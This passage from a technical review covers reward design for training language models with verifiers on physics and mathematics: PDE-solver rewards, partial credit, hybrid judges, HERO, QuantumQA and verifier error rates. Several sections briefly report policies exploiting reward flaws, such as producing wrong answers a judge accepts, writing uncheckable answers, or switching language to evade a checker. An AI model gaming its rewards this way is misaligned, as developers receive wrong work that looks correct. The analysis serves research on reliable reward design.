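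Some of what the models learned also applied outside the simulator's range. One exam problem involves a rocket leaving a planet near a star, a situation the scene language can't express. The 32-billion-parameter model failed it in all eight attempts before training and solved it in four of eight afterwards.

### Why the simulator training transferred better

The most likely reason is the variety of the problems. The beam problems all have the same structure, so one formula earns the full reward every time. The simulated scenes vary in structure, so a single formula would usually fail and the policy has to work out which equations apply. The shortcut filter also makes this necessary by removing questions that an oversimplified picture would answer correctly. The drop from 13.2% to 7.1% without the filter is the best evidence for this explanation, because only the selection of problems changed,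 not the model.

But the two studies also differ in other ways. The simulator study used models with two to twenty times as many parameters, and its training method limited the size of updates. Its tests were also larger, and they measured average improvement on real exam problems, which could come partly from better arithmetic or more careful reading, whereas the beam study tested one specific change in the physics. A fairer comparison would be to train a model on scenes without pulleys, for example, and then test it on scenes with them.

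Nor did the beam model fail to transfer altogether. Its results on moved supports did improve at first, before further training undid the gain.

### When the policy writes the solver

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, the policy writes solvers for partial differential equations. Each prompt gives an equation and specifies the inputs and outputs of a Python function, but not the numerical method. The training system runs the function on hidden cases with different grids, starting conditions and physical parameters, so a program that memorised one solution would fail on the others.

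A pass-or-fail test suits this task poorly, since two programs can both run and yet differ in accuracy by a factor of a thousand. The reward therefore combines a strict test of validity with two graded factors:

R = V × exp(−E/0.05) × exp(−D/2)

V is 1 if the program runs without errors, returns an array of the right shape and produces only finite numbers. Otherwise V is 0 and the program earns nothing. E is the error relative to the hidden reference solution u*, measured over all points in space and time:

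E = ‖u − u*‖ / ‖u*‖

where u is the program's solution and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares, weighted by the grid spacing. If D is zero, a valid program earns:

| Error E | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.98 |
| 1% | 0.82 |
| 5% | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.00005 |

The graded reward, exp(−E/0.05), is the probability that a program with error E passes a pass-or-fail test whose tolerance is drawn at random from an exponential distribution with a mean of 5%. The reward is therefore the average result of many such tests with different tolerances.

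The last factor checks how well the solution satisfies the equation itself. For the heat equation, ∂u/∂t = ν ∂²u/∂x², the training system computes both sides from the program's output and measures the difference, called the residual. Even a good numerical solution has a residual above zero because it exists only at grid points. The system therefore compares the program's residual ρ with that of the reference solution, ρ*:

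D = |ρ − ρ*| / ρ*

A residual twice the reference's gives D = 1 and reduces the reward by 39%. A residual of zero also gives D = 1, so a program can lose reward for satisfying the equation better than the reference does.

Training covered eight families of equations, including fluid flow, chemical reactions with diffusion, and shallow-water waves. Most programs from an untrained model crash before they produce anything to grade. The policy therefore first learned to imitate programs from a collection of 71 standard numerical schemes, and GRPO followed with groups of eight. A program counted as successful in a test case if its error was at most 1%:

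| Model | Success per attempt | At least one success in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, before and after training | 0% → 63% | 0% → 84% |
| 7 billion, before and after | 0% → 68% | 0% → 83% |
| 14 billion, before and after | 6% → 89% | 19% → 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted only | 24% | 50% |

These gains include the effect of imitation. The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model from 2025, also favours the trained models, whose training covered the same eight families. Only the largest trained model wrote accurate solvers for the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations, and it did so in 62% of attempts.

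Ten equations absent from training provide a harder test. For the seven-billion-parameter model, the share of cases solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 28% after imitation to 57% after reinforcement learning. For the largest model, that share fell from 60% to 50%, although its success rate per attempt rose from 14% to 21%. Successful solutions mostly combined familiar parts. One new equation describes a substance that drifts, spreads and reacts at the same time, and the seven-billion-parameter model solved it by adding reaction and diffusion terms to a scheme it had used for a fluid equation. The same model found at least one solution to the Korteweg–de Vries equation for water waves in 56% of cases before any training, but found none after imitation or reinforcement learning.

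The graded accuracy factor clearly helped. With the seven-billion-parameter model, adding it to the validity test raised success per attempt on the new equations from 3% to 10% and also improved results on the familiar ones. The benefit of the residual factor is less certain. On the familiar equations, the model scored 68% with it and 71% without. On the new equations, success per attempt was about the same either way, but the share of cases with at least one success in eight attempts was 57% with it and 33% without.

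All these scores depend on the reference solutions, which are themselves numerical. The paper acknowledges that exact verification isn't generally possible for such equations. The developers tested their solvers by refining the grid, comparing results with published solutions, and using the method of manufactured solutions. In the last method, the tester chooses a formula, works out the extra source term that would make it an exact solution, and runs the solver on the modified equation. For Darcy flow, the slow movement of fluid through porous rock, each halving of the grid spacing reduced the error by a factor of four, as theory predicts for that scheme.

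The Darcy results also show that the reward measures agreement with the reference solution, including its numerical error. The best generated programs matched the reference to about 15 decimal places, although the scheme's own error on grids of similar size was around 10⁻⁴, so they had evidently solved the same approximate equations. A more accurate method would match the reference less closely. With a tolerance scale of 5%, an error of 10⁻⁴ in the reference hardly affects the accuracy factor, but the 10⁻⁴ figure comes from a test on rock whose permeability varies smoothly. Some training problems have abrupt jumps in permeability, as in a checkerboard, and the reference could be considerably less accurate there.

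## Turning verdicts into a reward

A numerical solver's error is a number, so a formula can grade it. Most checks on written answers only pass or fail, and one response may need several: one for each part of the answer, one for its format, and others for units or conservation laws. To combine the results into a single reward, developers have to decide whether to give partial credit, how much to penalize a missing answer box, what to do when a check can't run, and whether a language model's judgment can override the program's result.

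GRPO complicates these decisions because it subtracts the group mean from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Multiplying every reward in a group by the same positive number therefore leaves the advantages unchanged. If all the other rewards in a group are zero, a reward of 0.1 produces the same advantage as a reward of 1.

### All or nothing, or partial credit

Suppose a problem asks for a speed and a direction. Of eight responses, one gets both right, five get only the speed, and two get neither. The advantages depend on whether the speed alone earns half marks:

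| Response | Number | All or nothing | Half marks for each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1 | +2.65 | +1.88 |
| Speed only | 5 | −0.38 | +0.21 |
| Neither | 2 | −0.38 | −1.46 |

With half marks, the update makes incomplete answers more probable, especially in a group with no complete answer. If four responses get only the speed right and four get neither part right, the first four have an advantage of +1, the same as if they had been fully correct. An all-or-nothing reward would give that group no signal.

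Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied when partial credit stops helping and starts to harm training. They proved, for a simplified kind of policy, that outputs with a mediocre reward can gain probability and stall training for an arbitrarily long time if the policy starts out more likely to produce them than the best output. They then trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on prompts that each set two conditions, such as starting the response with a verb. When the model initially met one condition much more often than the other, giving half the reward for meeting only one could lead it to learn just the easier condition, while rewarding only responses that met both could teach it both. When the two conditions were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work.

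The rule has exceptions. In some of Shang and colleagues' runs, the policy learned both conditions quickly with partial credit, even though one was much easier, and the all-or-nothing reward failed. They also cite work that started with partial credit, because the policy almost never gave a complete answer, and later switched to all or nothing. That order makes sense, since partial credit is most useful when complete answers are too rare to learn from. For physics problems, Yang recommends the plain right-or-wrong reward.

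### Problems with several answers

Physics problems often have parts (a), (b) and (c). Luo and colleagues, who trained models on olympiad problems, mark each part 0 or 1 and take the average:

R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N)/N

where N is the number of answers the problem requires. A response with three of four parts right earns 0.75.

The average treats the parts as equally important and independent, but often they are neither. In the beam problem with a load of 3P, the two reactions add up to 3P, so a response that finds 1.35P for the roller gets 1.65P for the pin by subtraction, and the second mark rewards very little extra physics. If each part of a four-part problem uses the result of the one before, a response can lose all four marks for an error in part (a) but loses only one for the same error in part (d).

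Rewarding code by the share of tests it passes creates a similar problem. If nine of ten tests are easy, a program that fails the only hard one still earns 0.9. *Beyond Binary* (2026) calls this cardinality bias and corrects it by weighting tests by difficulty. The same weighting could work for the parts of a physics problem, using the policy's success rate on each part to measure difficulty.

Some answers don't divide into parts that a program can mark, so *StructVRM* (2025) sorts problems by type. A program marks multiple-choice questions and other problems with predictable formats by exact match, and a trained model marks structured answers that may be partly correct.

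### Format conditions

A verifier has to find the answer before it can check it, so most training prompts prescribe a format, such as a boxed answer. The simplest way to enforce the format is to give a reward of 0 to any response that doesn't use it. Some developers also reward the format separately. Hage and Buehler, for example, assigned it a third of the reward in their beam experiment. A separate reward helps a policy that seldom uses the format at first.

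A format bonus can have more influence than its size suggests. If all eight responses are wrong but three use the right format and earn 0.1 for it, those three get an advantage of +1.29, the same as they would get if the bonus were 1. That advantage trains the policy to use the right format even though the answers are wrong.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out another problem with adding rewards together. Suppose two responses are each scored with two pass-or-fail rewards, one for format and one for correctness. If one response earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding the results, so the advantage is 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both (using the sample standard deviation). When they trained models to solve mathematics problems within a length limit, accuracy on AIME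 was up to 6.3 percentage points higher with GDPO than with GRPO.

Separate normalisation doesn't stop the policy from optimising for the easier reward. Liu and colleagues found that a larger weight on the harder reward often failed to prevent this. They got better results with a gate, which counts the easy reward only if the response reaches a set score on the hard one. The training logs in *What Broke & Why* (2026) support the gate but not the normalisation. None of four attempts to normalise rewards separately beat a version that gave extra rewards only for correct answers. One of the four ran out of memory, and the logs come from a single project, so they are weak evidence about the method in general. Still, both sources support rewarding format, brevity or units only when the answer is right.

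### When the verifier can't run

A density matrix with a negative eigenvalue is a wrong answer, but an answer may still be right if the verifier couldn't find a matrix in the text. If the verifier returns 0 in both cases, the training code can't distinguish them, so it penalizes correct answers that the verifier failed to parse.

Suppose that the verifier accepts two of eight responses, rejects five, and runs out of time on the last. The training code can treat the time-out in three ways:

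| Treatment of the time-out | Accepted responses | Rejected responses | Timed-out response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as wrong | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Counts as right | +1.29 | −0.77 | +1.29 |
| Left out of the group | +1.58 | −0.63 | 0 |

Counting time-outs as wrong teaches the policy to avoid long formulas, including correct ones. Counting them as right is worse, because the policy can learn to write answers that no program can check. Leaving them out is usually best, but when the policy is likely to be wrong, it still does better with an uncheckable answer, at 0, than with a checkable one, at −0.63. Developers who leave time-outs out need to watch whether the share of uncheckable responses grows during training.

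The cause of the failure matters too. The policy can learn to avoid omitting the box or writing broken LaTeX, so a reward of 0 is reasonable for those mistakes. But a time-out in `simplify`, or a function the parser doesn't support, is a limitation of the verifier.

Logic puzzles need the same distinction for a different reason. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on puzzles in which the premises may prove a statement, disprove it or leave it undecided. The model writes a Lean proof of the statement, a Lean proof of its negation, and a natural-language argument that neither follows from the premises. Lean's verdicts contribute to the reward for the two proofs but not for the argument. This is sensible because a failed proof doesn't show that the premises leave the statement undecided.

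### A judge for the rejected responses

A model judge can also review the responses that the rules reject, as in the high-energy physics study that tested answers with SymPy first. Huang and colleagues used this kind of hybrid verifier for training, with Math-Verify as the rule-based component.

This order suits rule-based checkers, which seldom accept a wrong answer but often reject a correct one. It also limits the harm from a mediocre judge. The main experiment used a judge with 1.5 billion parameters. Among the rejected responses from one dataset, it found half of the correct answers, and 70% of the answers it accepted were correct. If the rules accepted 92 of 100 correct answers and no wrong ones, this judge would recover four of the other eight and let in about two wrong answers. Together, the two checkers would accept about 98 answers, 96 of them correct, for a precision of 98%.

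Huang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with each verifier. The model trained with the hybrid averaged 57.3% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the rules alone, but took 25.7% longer to train. The gap was 3.6 points on general science questions, where the rules marked only 47% of correct answers as correct.

The judge can add acceptances but not remove them, so it never corrects a false positive from the rules. Any wrong answer it accepts also earns the full reward. Some judges that scored better on a fixed test set gave worse results in training because the policy learned to produce wrong answers that they accepted.

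### HERO: ranking within the verdicts

A model can also influence the reward without changing any verdict. *Hybrid Reinforcement*, the October 2025 comparison of tolerant and strict checkers, introduced a method called HERO that works this way. It combines a rule-based verifier with a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, which gives each response a score with no fixed upper limit. For each problem, HERO goes through these steps:

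1. The rules divide the responses into accepted and rejected.
2. The reward model scores every response.
3. HERO rescales the scores within each of the two sets, so that rejected responses get rewards near 0 and accepted ones get rewards near 1.

If m is a response's score, and min and max are the lowest and highest scores among responses with the same verdict, the reward is

- rejected: −α + 2α(m − min)/(max − min)
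- accepted: (1 − β) + 2β(m − min)/(max − min)

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The constants α and β set how far the scores can move the reward. For problems that are easy to check, the researchers set both to 0.05, which gives rejected responses a reward between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. Every rejected response therefore gets a lower reward than every accepted one. For harder or mixed problems, they used 0.1.

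For example, a group might contain two accepted responses with scores of 6 and 2, and six rejected ones with scores of 5, 3, 1, 0, −1 and −3. The accepted responses receive rewards of 1.05 and 0.95, which become advantages of +1.84 and +1.61. The rejected responses have advantages between −0.46 and −0.69. These are close to the +1.73 and −0.58 that the verdicts alone would give.

In a group with no accepted response, the reward model has much more influence. If eight rejected responses have evenly spaced scores, their rewards run from −0.05 to 0.05, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation stretches them to advantages from −1.53 to +1.53. Making α smaller doesn't change this. HERO is meant to extract a signal from such groups, but in them the policy learns from the reward model alone. The benefit depends on whether the top-ranked response is a correct one that the rules missed or a persuasive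 wrong one.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* gives some evidence that the ranking is useful. In groups with both accepted and rejected responses, the study measured how often the reward model scored an accepted response above a rejected one. The median across groups was 92% and the mean 79%, but the ranking was close to chance in about one group in seven. HERO uses the scores to rank responses that share a verdict, which this test did not measure.

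The main experiment trained a four-billion-parameter model on 2,000 mathematics problems of each kind, or 1,000 of each for the mixed set. Before reinforcement learning, it scored 48.2% on tests that are easy to check and 47.1% on tests that are hard to check. Afterwards, it scored:

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model only | Rules only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
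| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1% | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

HERO has the best average in every row, but the size of its lead is less certain. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the hard-to-check tests, with one response per problem, and much of the largest gain comes from a test of 250 problems on which HERO scored 73.2% and the rule-based reward 61.0%. With a second, weaker model, HERO again had the best averages, but after the same training it scored lower than the rule-based reward on that test, at 28.4% against 31.6%. The "hard to check" training problems were those on which the verifier rejected a generated solution, so some may have been difficult to solve rather than hard to check.

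Giving the verdicts priority over the reward model's scores seems to matter. On the 250-problem test, a plain weighted sum of verdict and score reached 61.4% at best. When training used only the reward model's scores on hard-to-check problems, the average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% to below 20%. A reward model ten times as large did not clearly improve HERO.

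HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary more. The paper reports that this weighting raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.2% on the 250-problem test. But the published formula multiplies every reward in a group by the same weight, and GRPO cancels a common factor. Either the code applies the weight to the advantages instead, or the improvement is due to chance.

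*G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the order of the responses. It ranks accepted responses above rejected ones, uses a model's score to order those with the same verdict, and spaces the advantages evenly from +2 to −2. On medical questions, a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 65.2% with this method, compared with 62.7% using GRPO and rule-based rewards. In assessing clinical trials for bias, it averaged 59.5% compared with 57.7%, though a reward that checked individual steps by rule averaged 60.8%.

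Evenly spaced advantages can make wrong answers more probable when few responses are correct. With two correct responses out of eight, the advantages are +2, +1.43, +0.86, +0.29 and so on down to −2. The third and fourth belong to wrong answers, so the update makes those answers more probable. In such a group, HERO would give every wrong answer a negative advantage.

### How QuantumQA combines verdicts and scores

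HERO uses one verdict per response. Qu and colleagues, who built the QuantumQA dataset, combine several verdicts with a model's opinions. Their reward model judges each response on mathematical correctness, physical consistency and following instructions. For each of these, it uses three numbers:

- The verdict v comes from the execution suite, the collection of scripts that test such things as unitarity. It is 1 if the response satisfies the check, −1 if it violates the check, and 0 if the check couldn't run. No script exists for following instructions.
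- The semantic score s, between 0 and 1, is a language model's estimate of the quality of the response.
- The weight w, also between 0 and 1, sets how much this aspect counts. The model computes it from the response and the verdicts.

The language model has four billion parameters. It learned to produce s and w by imitating two larger models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were given the verdicts when they rated the training examples.

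The reward model then merges the verdict and the score:

s′ = λ(v) + (1 − λ(v))s

Here λ(v) is the trust placed in the verdict. It is 1 for a satisfied check and 0 for one that couldn't run. For a violation, Qu and colleagues specify only a small positive constant. The final reward is the sum of w × s′ over the three aspects. With a semantic score of 0.6 and a constant of 0.05, the rule gives:

| Verdict | λ | Merged score s′ |
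|---|---|---|
| Satisfied (1) | 1 | 1.00 |
| Could not run (0) | 0 | 0.60 |
| Violated (−1) | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.62 |

A detected violation therefore scores slightly higher than an unchecked answer. This holds for any positive λ, because s′ − s = λ(1 − s) is never negative. The April 2026 preprint and the version published at the ACL conference in July have the same formula and the same values of λ, so this isn't a misprint in one edition.

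The reward can still fall after a violation, but only through the parts that the model has learned, such as the weight. If the weight is 0.8 for an unchecked answer, that aspect contributes 0.48. A violation with the same weight contributes 0.496, so the weight has to drop below 0.774 for the violation to lower the reward. The instructions don't clearly encourage this drop, because Claude and Gemini are told to give higher weights to aspects that a program can verify. The weights don't have to add up to 1, so a higher weight always increases the reward.

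The semantic score may also fall, because Claude and Gemini were given the violation when they set the target scores for the reward model. According to the text, the reward model also receives the verdicts as input, though the formula does not include them. But any such fall depends on how a language model weighs a broken physical law, and the rule does not guarantee a penalty. Pulling the score towards 0 instead of 1 would guarantee one. With s′ = (1 − λ)s, the example would give 0.57, and a larger λ would mean a larger penalty.

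Qu and colleagues say they weaken the effect of failed checks to keep training stable. Their rule gives a pass full trust, whatever the semantic score, and a violation almost none. For physical constraints, this is backwards, because a violation is much stronger evidence than a pass. The rule would make more sense if many of the violations were really parsing failures, but those have a separate verdict of 0.

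### What the reward model achieved

Qu and colleagues first trained an eight-billion-parameter model to imitate the dataset's solutions and then used the reward model for reinforcement learning with PPO. Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba, scored the solutions to multi-step problems from 0 to 1. The results, with several variants of the reward, were:

| Training | Multi-step problems | Short answers |
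|---|---|---|
| None | 0.512 | 0.792 |
| Imitation only | 0.621 | 0.817 |
| Imitation, then the full reward | 0.680 | 0.897 |
| … without the mathematics verifier | 0.636 | 0.877 |
| … without the physics verifier | 0.640 | 0.865 |
| … without the score for following instructions | 0.654 | 0.892 |
| … with fixed weights | 0.645 | 0.877 |
| Imitation, then a general preference model | 0.600 | 0.821 |

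Training with the general preference model, Skywork-Reward, left the policy slightly worse at multi-step problems than imitation alone did. Skywork-Reward rewards responses that people tend to prefer, and in quantum mechanics a wrong derivation can look as good as a right one.

Removing either verifier eliminates about two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning, so the verdicts evidently carry useful information. But removing the score for following instructions, which has little to do with physics, eliminates nearly half of the gain. The differences between the variants are small, and without repeated runs it is hard to rank the components. The results also don't show that violations lower the reward. Since a pass raises the merged score to 1, the verifiers' entire benefit could come from rewarding passes.

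Some of the improvement carried over to two outside benchmarks, where accuracy on quantum mechanics questions rose to 46.6% and 42.3%, from 41.8% and 35.2% with imitation alone. Training with GRPO instead of PPO also worked, but the model scored lower on multi-step problems, at 0.655.

The multi-step scores depend on a model judge that also helped write the dataset. This could favour models trained on its style, though imitation and reinforcement learning both started from the same data. On 100 responses, the judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with that of four human experts.

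People also reviewed solutions to 100 problems without knowing which model had written them:

| Outcome | Untrained model | Imitation only | With the full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38% | 48% | 62% |
| Logical or physical error | 52% | 41% | 28% |
| Calculation error | 10% | 11% | 10% |

This is the best evidence that the training worked, because no model did the marking. A gain of 14 points on 100 problems is near the limit of what chance could produce, but it agrees with the judge's scores. The whole improvement came from fewer logical and physical errors. Calculation errors hardly changed, which is surprising because removing the mathematics verifier hurt performance the most.

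### Strict checks or a lenient judge?

Qu and colleagues compared the execution suite with the semantic scorer on 500 responses, and 158 of them (31.6%) failed the suite but scored at least 0.8 on the semantic scorer. They conclude that the model often reasons correctly but makes errors in exact computation or format, and that a purely strict reward would discard this correct reasoning. But a scorer that was too lenient would produce the same figures. The scorer is a small model trained to imitate other models' judgments, so a high score doesn't show that a derivation is right.

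In the human review, 48% of responses were correct after imitation. At that rate, 240 of the 500 responses here would be correct. The suite passed only 191, so it would have failed at least 49 correct responses. The scorer passed 324, so it would have passed at least 84 wrong ones. At the final model's rate of 62%, or 310 correct responses, those minimums would be 119 and 14. These estimates are rough because the 500 responses may have been easier or harder than the reviewed problems, but at either rate, both explanations are partly true.

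The comparison can't separate the 158 cases any further, though they have different causes that call for different remedies. If the suite couldn't parse a response, relying on the semantic score is reasonable. Small numerical deviations may call for a wider tolerance. If a response really violates a physical law, a high semantic score is the scorer's error, and rewarding the response teaches the policy bad physics. The suite's three-valued verdict already separates parsing failures from violations, so reporting the 158 cases by verdict, with an expert's opinion on a sample of each, would do much to settle the question.

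## How often verifiers are wrong, and what that does to training

Several groups have measured how often verifiers err by comparing their verdicts with labels from people or from a stronger model.

### Measured error rates

Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on answers that a 32-billion-parameter model had given to problems from four mathematics training sets and one general science set. GPT-4o supplied the labels, which closely matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000. Precision in mathematics was about 0.99 or higher for every checker. The other results were:

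| Checker | Recall, mathematics | Recall, general science | Precision, general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matcher from the training library verl | 0.86 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-Math checker | 0.92 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Math-Verify | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.98 |

The science set covers fields as different as physics and finance. Recall also depends on problem difficulty and on the policy. Math-Verify accepted 95% of correct answers on an easier mathematics set and 88% on a harder one, and it missed more correct answers from strong models than from weak ones. A checker's recall may therefore fall as training improves the policy.

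*Where the Verifier Fails* measures false negatives without any labels. The audit starts from 4,990 reference answers and rewrites them in ways that can't change their meaning, for example by adding a full stop. Any rejection of a rewrite is then certainly a mistake. Each checker faced only the kinds of rewrite that it is supposed to handle:

| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
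|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50%) |
| Strings, then numbers, then SymPy | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

The simplest program, a string normaliser, came first partly because half of the rewrites changed only spaces or punctuation, which it is designed to remove. Models don't write answers in those proportions, so the percentages aren't error rates in training. The settings matter a lot, since the two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on half of the pairs. The checker that uses SymPy as its last step never rejected a correct rewrite, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of them.

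*Reasoning over mathematical objects* reports what looks like a far worse result. On its Principia VerifyBench, a set of 168 answers with human labels, Math-Verify agreed with the labels in 5.95% of cases and OpenAI's o3 in 94.05%. The figures add up to 100% because the researchers sampled only answers on which the two verifiers disagreed, so exactly one was right each time. They sampled 100 disagreements in each direction and kept those that two annotators labelled the same way. The result shows that o3 is usually right when the two disagree about a matrix, an inequality or a piecewise function. It doesn't show how often Math-Verify is wrong overall, because the set leaves out every answer on which the two agreed.

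The published precision and recall imply that Math-Verify accepted 93 of the set's 168 answers, and that 88 of those 93 were false positives. Sampling equal numbers in each direction may exaggerate the problem, but near-perfect precision on short answers evidently doesn't extend to complicated ones.

To compare subjects, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, had experts label responses to about 4,000 university-level and competition questions. Every verifier they tested was a language model. Three of them, given the full response and room to reason, had these accuracies:

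| Verifier | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-9B-C, trained for checking | 82.8% | 94.0% | 96.2% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, general | 85.4% | 97.0% | 92.6% | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, general | 81.1% | 95.4% | 85.3% | 62.3% |

The biology figures are the least certain, because the percentages fit a set of 249 questions, not the roughly 1,000 that the paper describes. Physics and chemistry answers were easier to judge than mathematical ones for all three models. Rule-based checkers therefore probably have low recall in general science because answers can be written in many ways that a language model can read but a fixed program can't, not because scientific answers are harder to judge.

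### When the reference answer is wrong

A verifier that compares answers perfectly still gives the wrong verdict if the stored answer is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from theoretical physicists. The problems include values for the physical quantities, some of which don't affect the answer, and require numerical answers so that the verifier doesn't have to compare formulas. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent with web access, got 49 of the 50 right.

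Errors in the reference solutions initially lowered Astra's score. Its answers to several further problems didn't match the references, so the team went back to the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Each corrected solution agreed with Astra's. After the final runs, the team also discovered that two questions didn't specify a convention, and widened the grading key to accept the models' choices.

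Errors like these matter more as models improve. Suppose 4% of the reference answers in a dataset are wrong. If a model answers half of 1,000 questions correctly, the verifier rejects its 500 wrong answers and about 20 correct ones, so about 4% of the rejections are mistaken. If the model answers 98% correctly, the verifier rejects 20 wrong answers and about 39 correct ones, so about two thirds of the rejections are mistaken.

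When a problem's reference answer is wrong, the verifier marks every correct response as incorrect. If GRPO samples eight responses and none matches the reference, the group has no effect on training. But if one response makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the solution, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and gives each of the other seven, including any correct ones, −0.38.

The survey by Gupta and Joshi describes an experiment in which Zhu and Kang deliberately replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself tended to give. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the references and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. However, 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers turned out to be correct.

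Synthetic datasets can also contain wrong reference answers. For the 248,748 training problems in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, the open model GPT-OSS-120B answered each question eight times, and an answer became the reference if at least five attempts agreed on it. The same model scores only 58% on the project's benchmark. Requiring agreement removes many errors, but not those that the model makes consistently.

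### How random errors shrink the learning signal

The false positive rate, ρ⁺, is the share of wrong responses that the verifier accepts. The false negative rate, ρ⁻, is the share of correct responses that it rejects, which equals 1 minus recall. The false positive rate is not 1 minus precision, because precision is measured over accepted responses and ρ⁺ over wrong ones.

Suppose that errors are random, so that the chance of one depends only on whether the response is correct. A correct response then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average, and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference is

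J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If c is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is ρ⁺ + Jc. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which is on average ρ⁺ + J × mean(c), so ρ⁺ cancels and this remains:

J × (c − mean(c))

The training signal from the verifier is J times the signal from a perfect verifier. If J is 1, the verifier makes no errors. If J is 0, its verdicts carry no information, and if J is negative, it rewards wrong answers more than correct ones.

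On general science, Math-Verify has a recall of 0.47 and a precision of 0.98. Given 1,000 responses, half of them correct, it would accept 235 of the 500 correct ones. Those would make up 98% of everything it accepts, so it would accept about 240 in total, of which about 5 are wrong. The false positive rate ρ⁺ is then 5/500 = 0.01, the false negative rate ρ⁻ is 0.53, and J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ is about 0.46.

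GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which recovers part of the lost signal. The verdicts now have a standard deviation of √(0.24 × 0.76) = 0.43, compared with 0.5 for a perfect verifier. In a large group, the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong responses is therefore 0.46/0.43 = 1.08, or 54% of the gap of 2 that a perfect verifier would give. More groups also provide no training signal, because the chance that all eight responses get the same verdict rises from 0.8% to 11%.

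In a small group, one error can change a lot. In the falling-stone example, the first and fourth of eight responses were correct. Suppose that the fourth ends its answer with a full stop and the verifier rejects it. The advantages change as follows, with the opposite error, one wrong response accepted, for comparison:

| Response | No error | One correct response rejected | One wrong response accepted |
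|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | +1.73 | +2.65 | +1.29 |
| Misjudged | none | −0.38 | +1.29 |
| Wrong and rejected | −0.58 | −0.38 | −0.77 |

If the verifier rejects one of the two correct responses, training treats that response exactly like the six wrong ones and reinforces the other correct response more strongly than before. J is then 0.5 in this group, and the average gap between correct and wrong responses falls from 2.31 to 1.51, 65% of its former size. If the verifier instead accepts one of the six wrong responses, J is 0.83 and the gap is 1.72, but training makes a wrong answer more probable.

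J weights the two error rates equally, but false positives seem to do more harm. Gupta and Joshi cite code-generation experiments by Rad and colleagues, in which a model trained with perfect verdicts scored 20.8. With J at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation may be part of the reason. Suppose a tenth of responses are correct and J is 0.5. If all the errors are false negatives, the verifier accepts 5% of responses, and the average gap in advantage between correct and incorrect responses is 2.29. If all the errors are false positives, it accepts 55% and the gap is 1.01.

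### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

The formula for J holds only for random errors. Gupta and Joshi call an error systematic if it depends on some feature of the problem or the response, such as a format or a keyword. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy can produce that feature often enough for training to reinforce it. The survey's main conclusion, from 58 studies, is that this distinction matters more than the error rate.

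Policies can learn despite a lot of random error in their rewards. Lv and colleagues, whom the survey cites, reversed the rewards for 40% of training questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. When they reversed half of the rewards, which makes J 0, the model learned nothing, as the formula predicts.

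In the same study, however, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time, so a model that learned more slowly would end up with a lower score. They also left out the usual limit on update size, and adding it back in a short test recovered about 6 points.

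Most systematic errors that the policy can't exploit make training less effective but don't ruin it. In a test of *TinyV*, a small judge that re-examines rejected answers, accuracy rose from 51.8% with an ordinary rule-based checker to 54.5% when the judge corrected the checker's false negatives. Policies also adapt to a checker's quirks. In one experiment, the checker rejected answers in English, so the policy learned to answer in Chinese.

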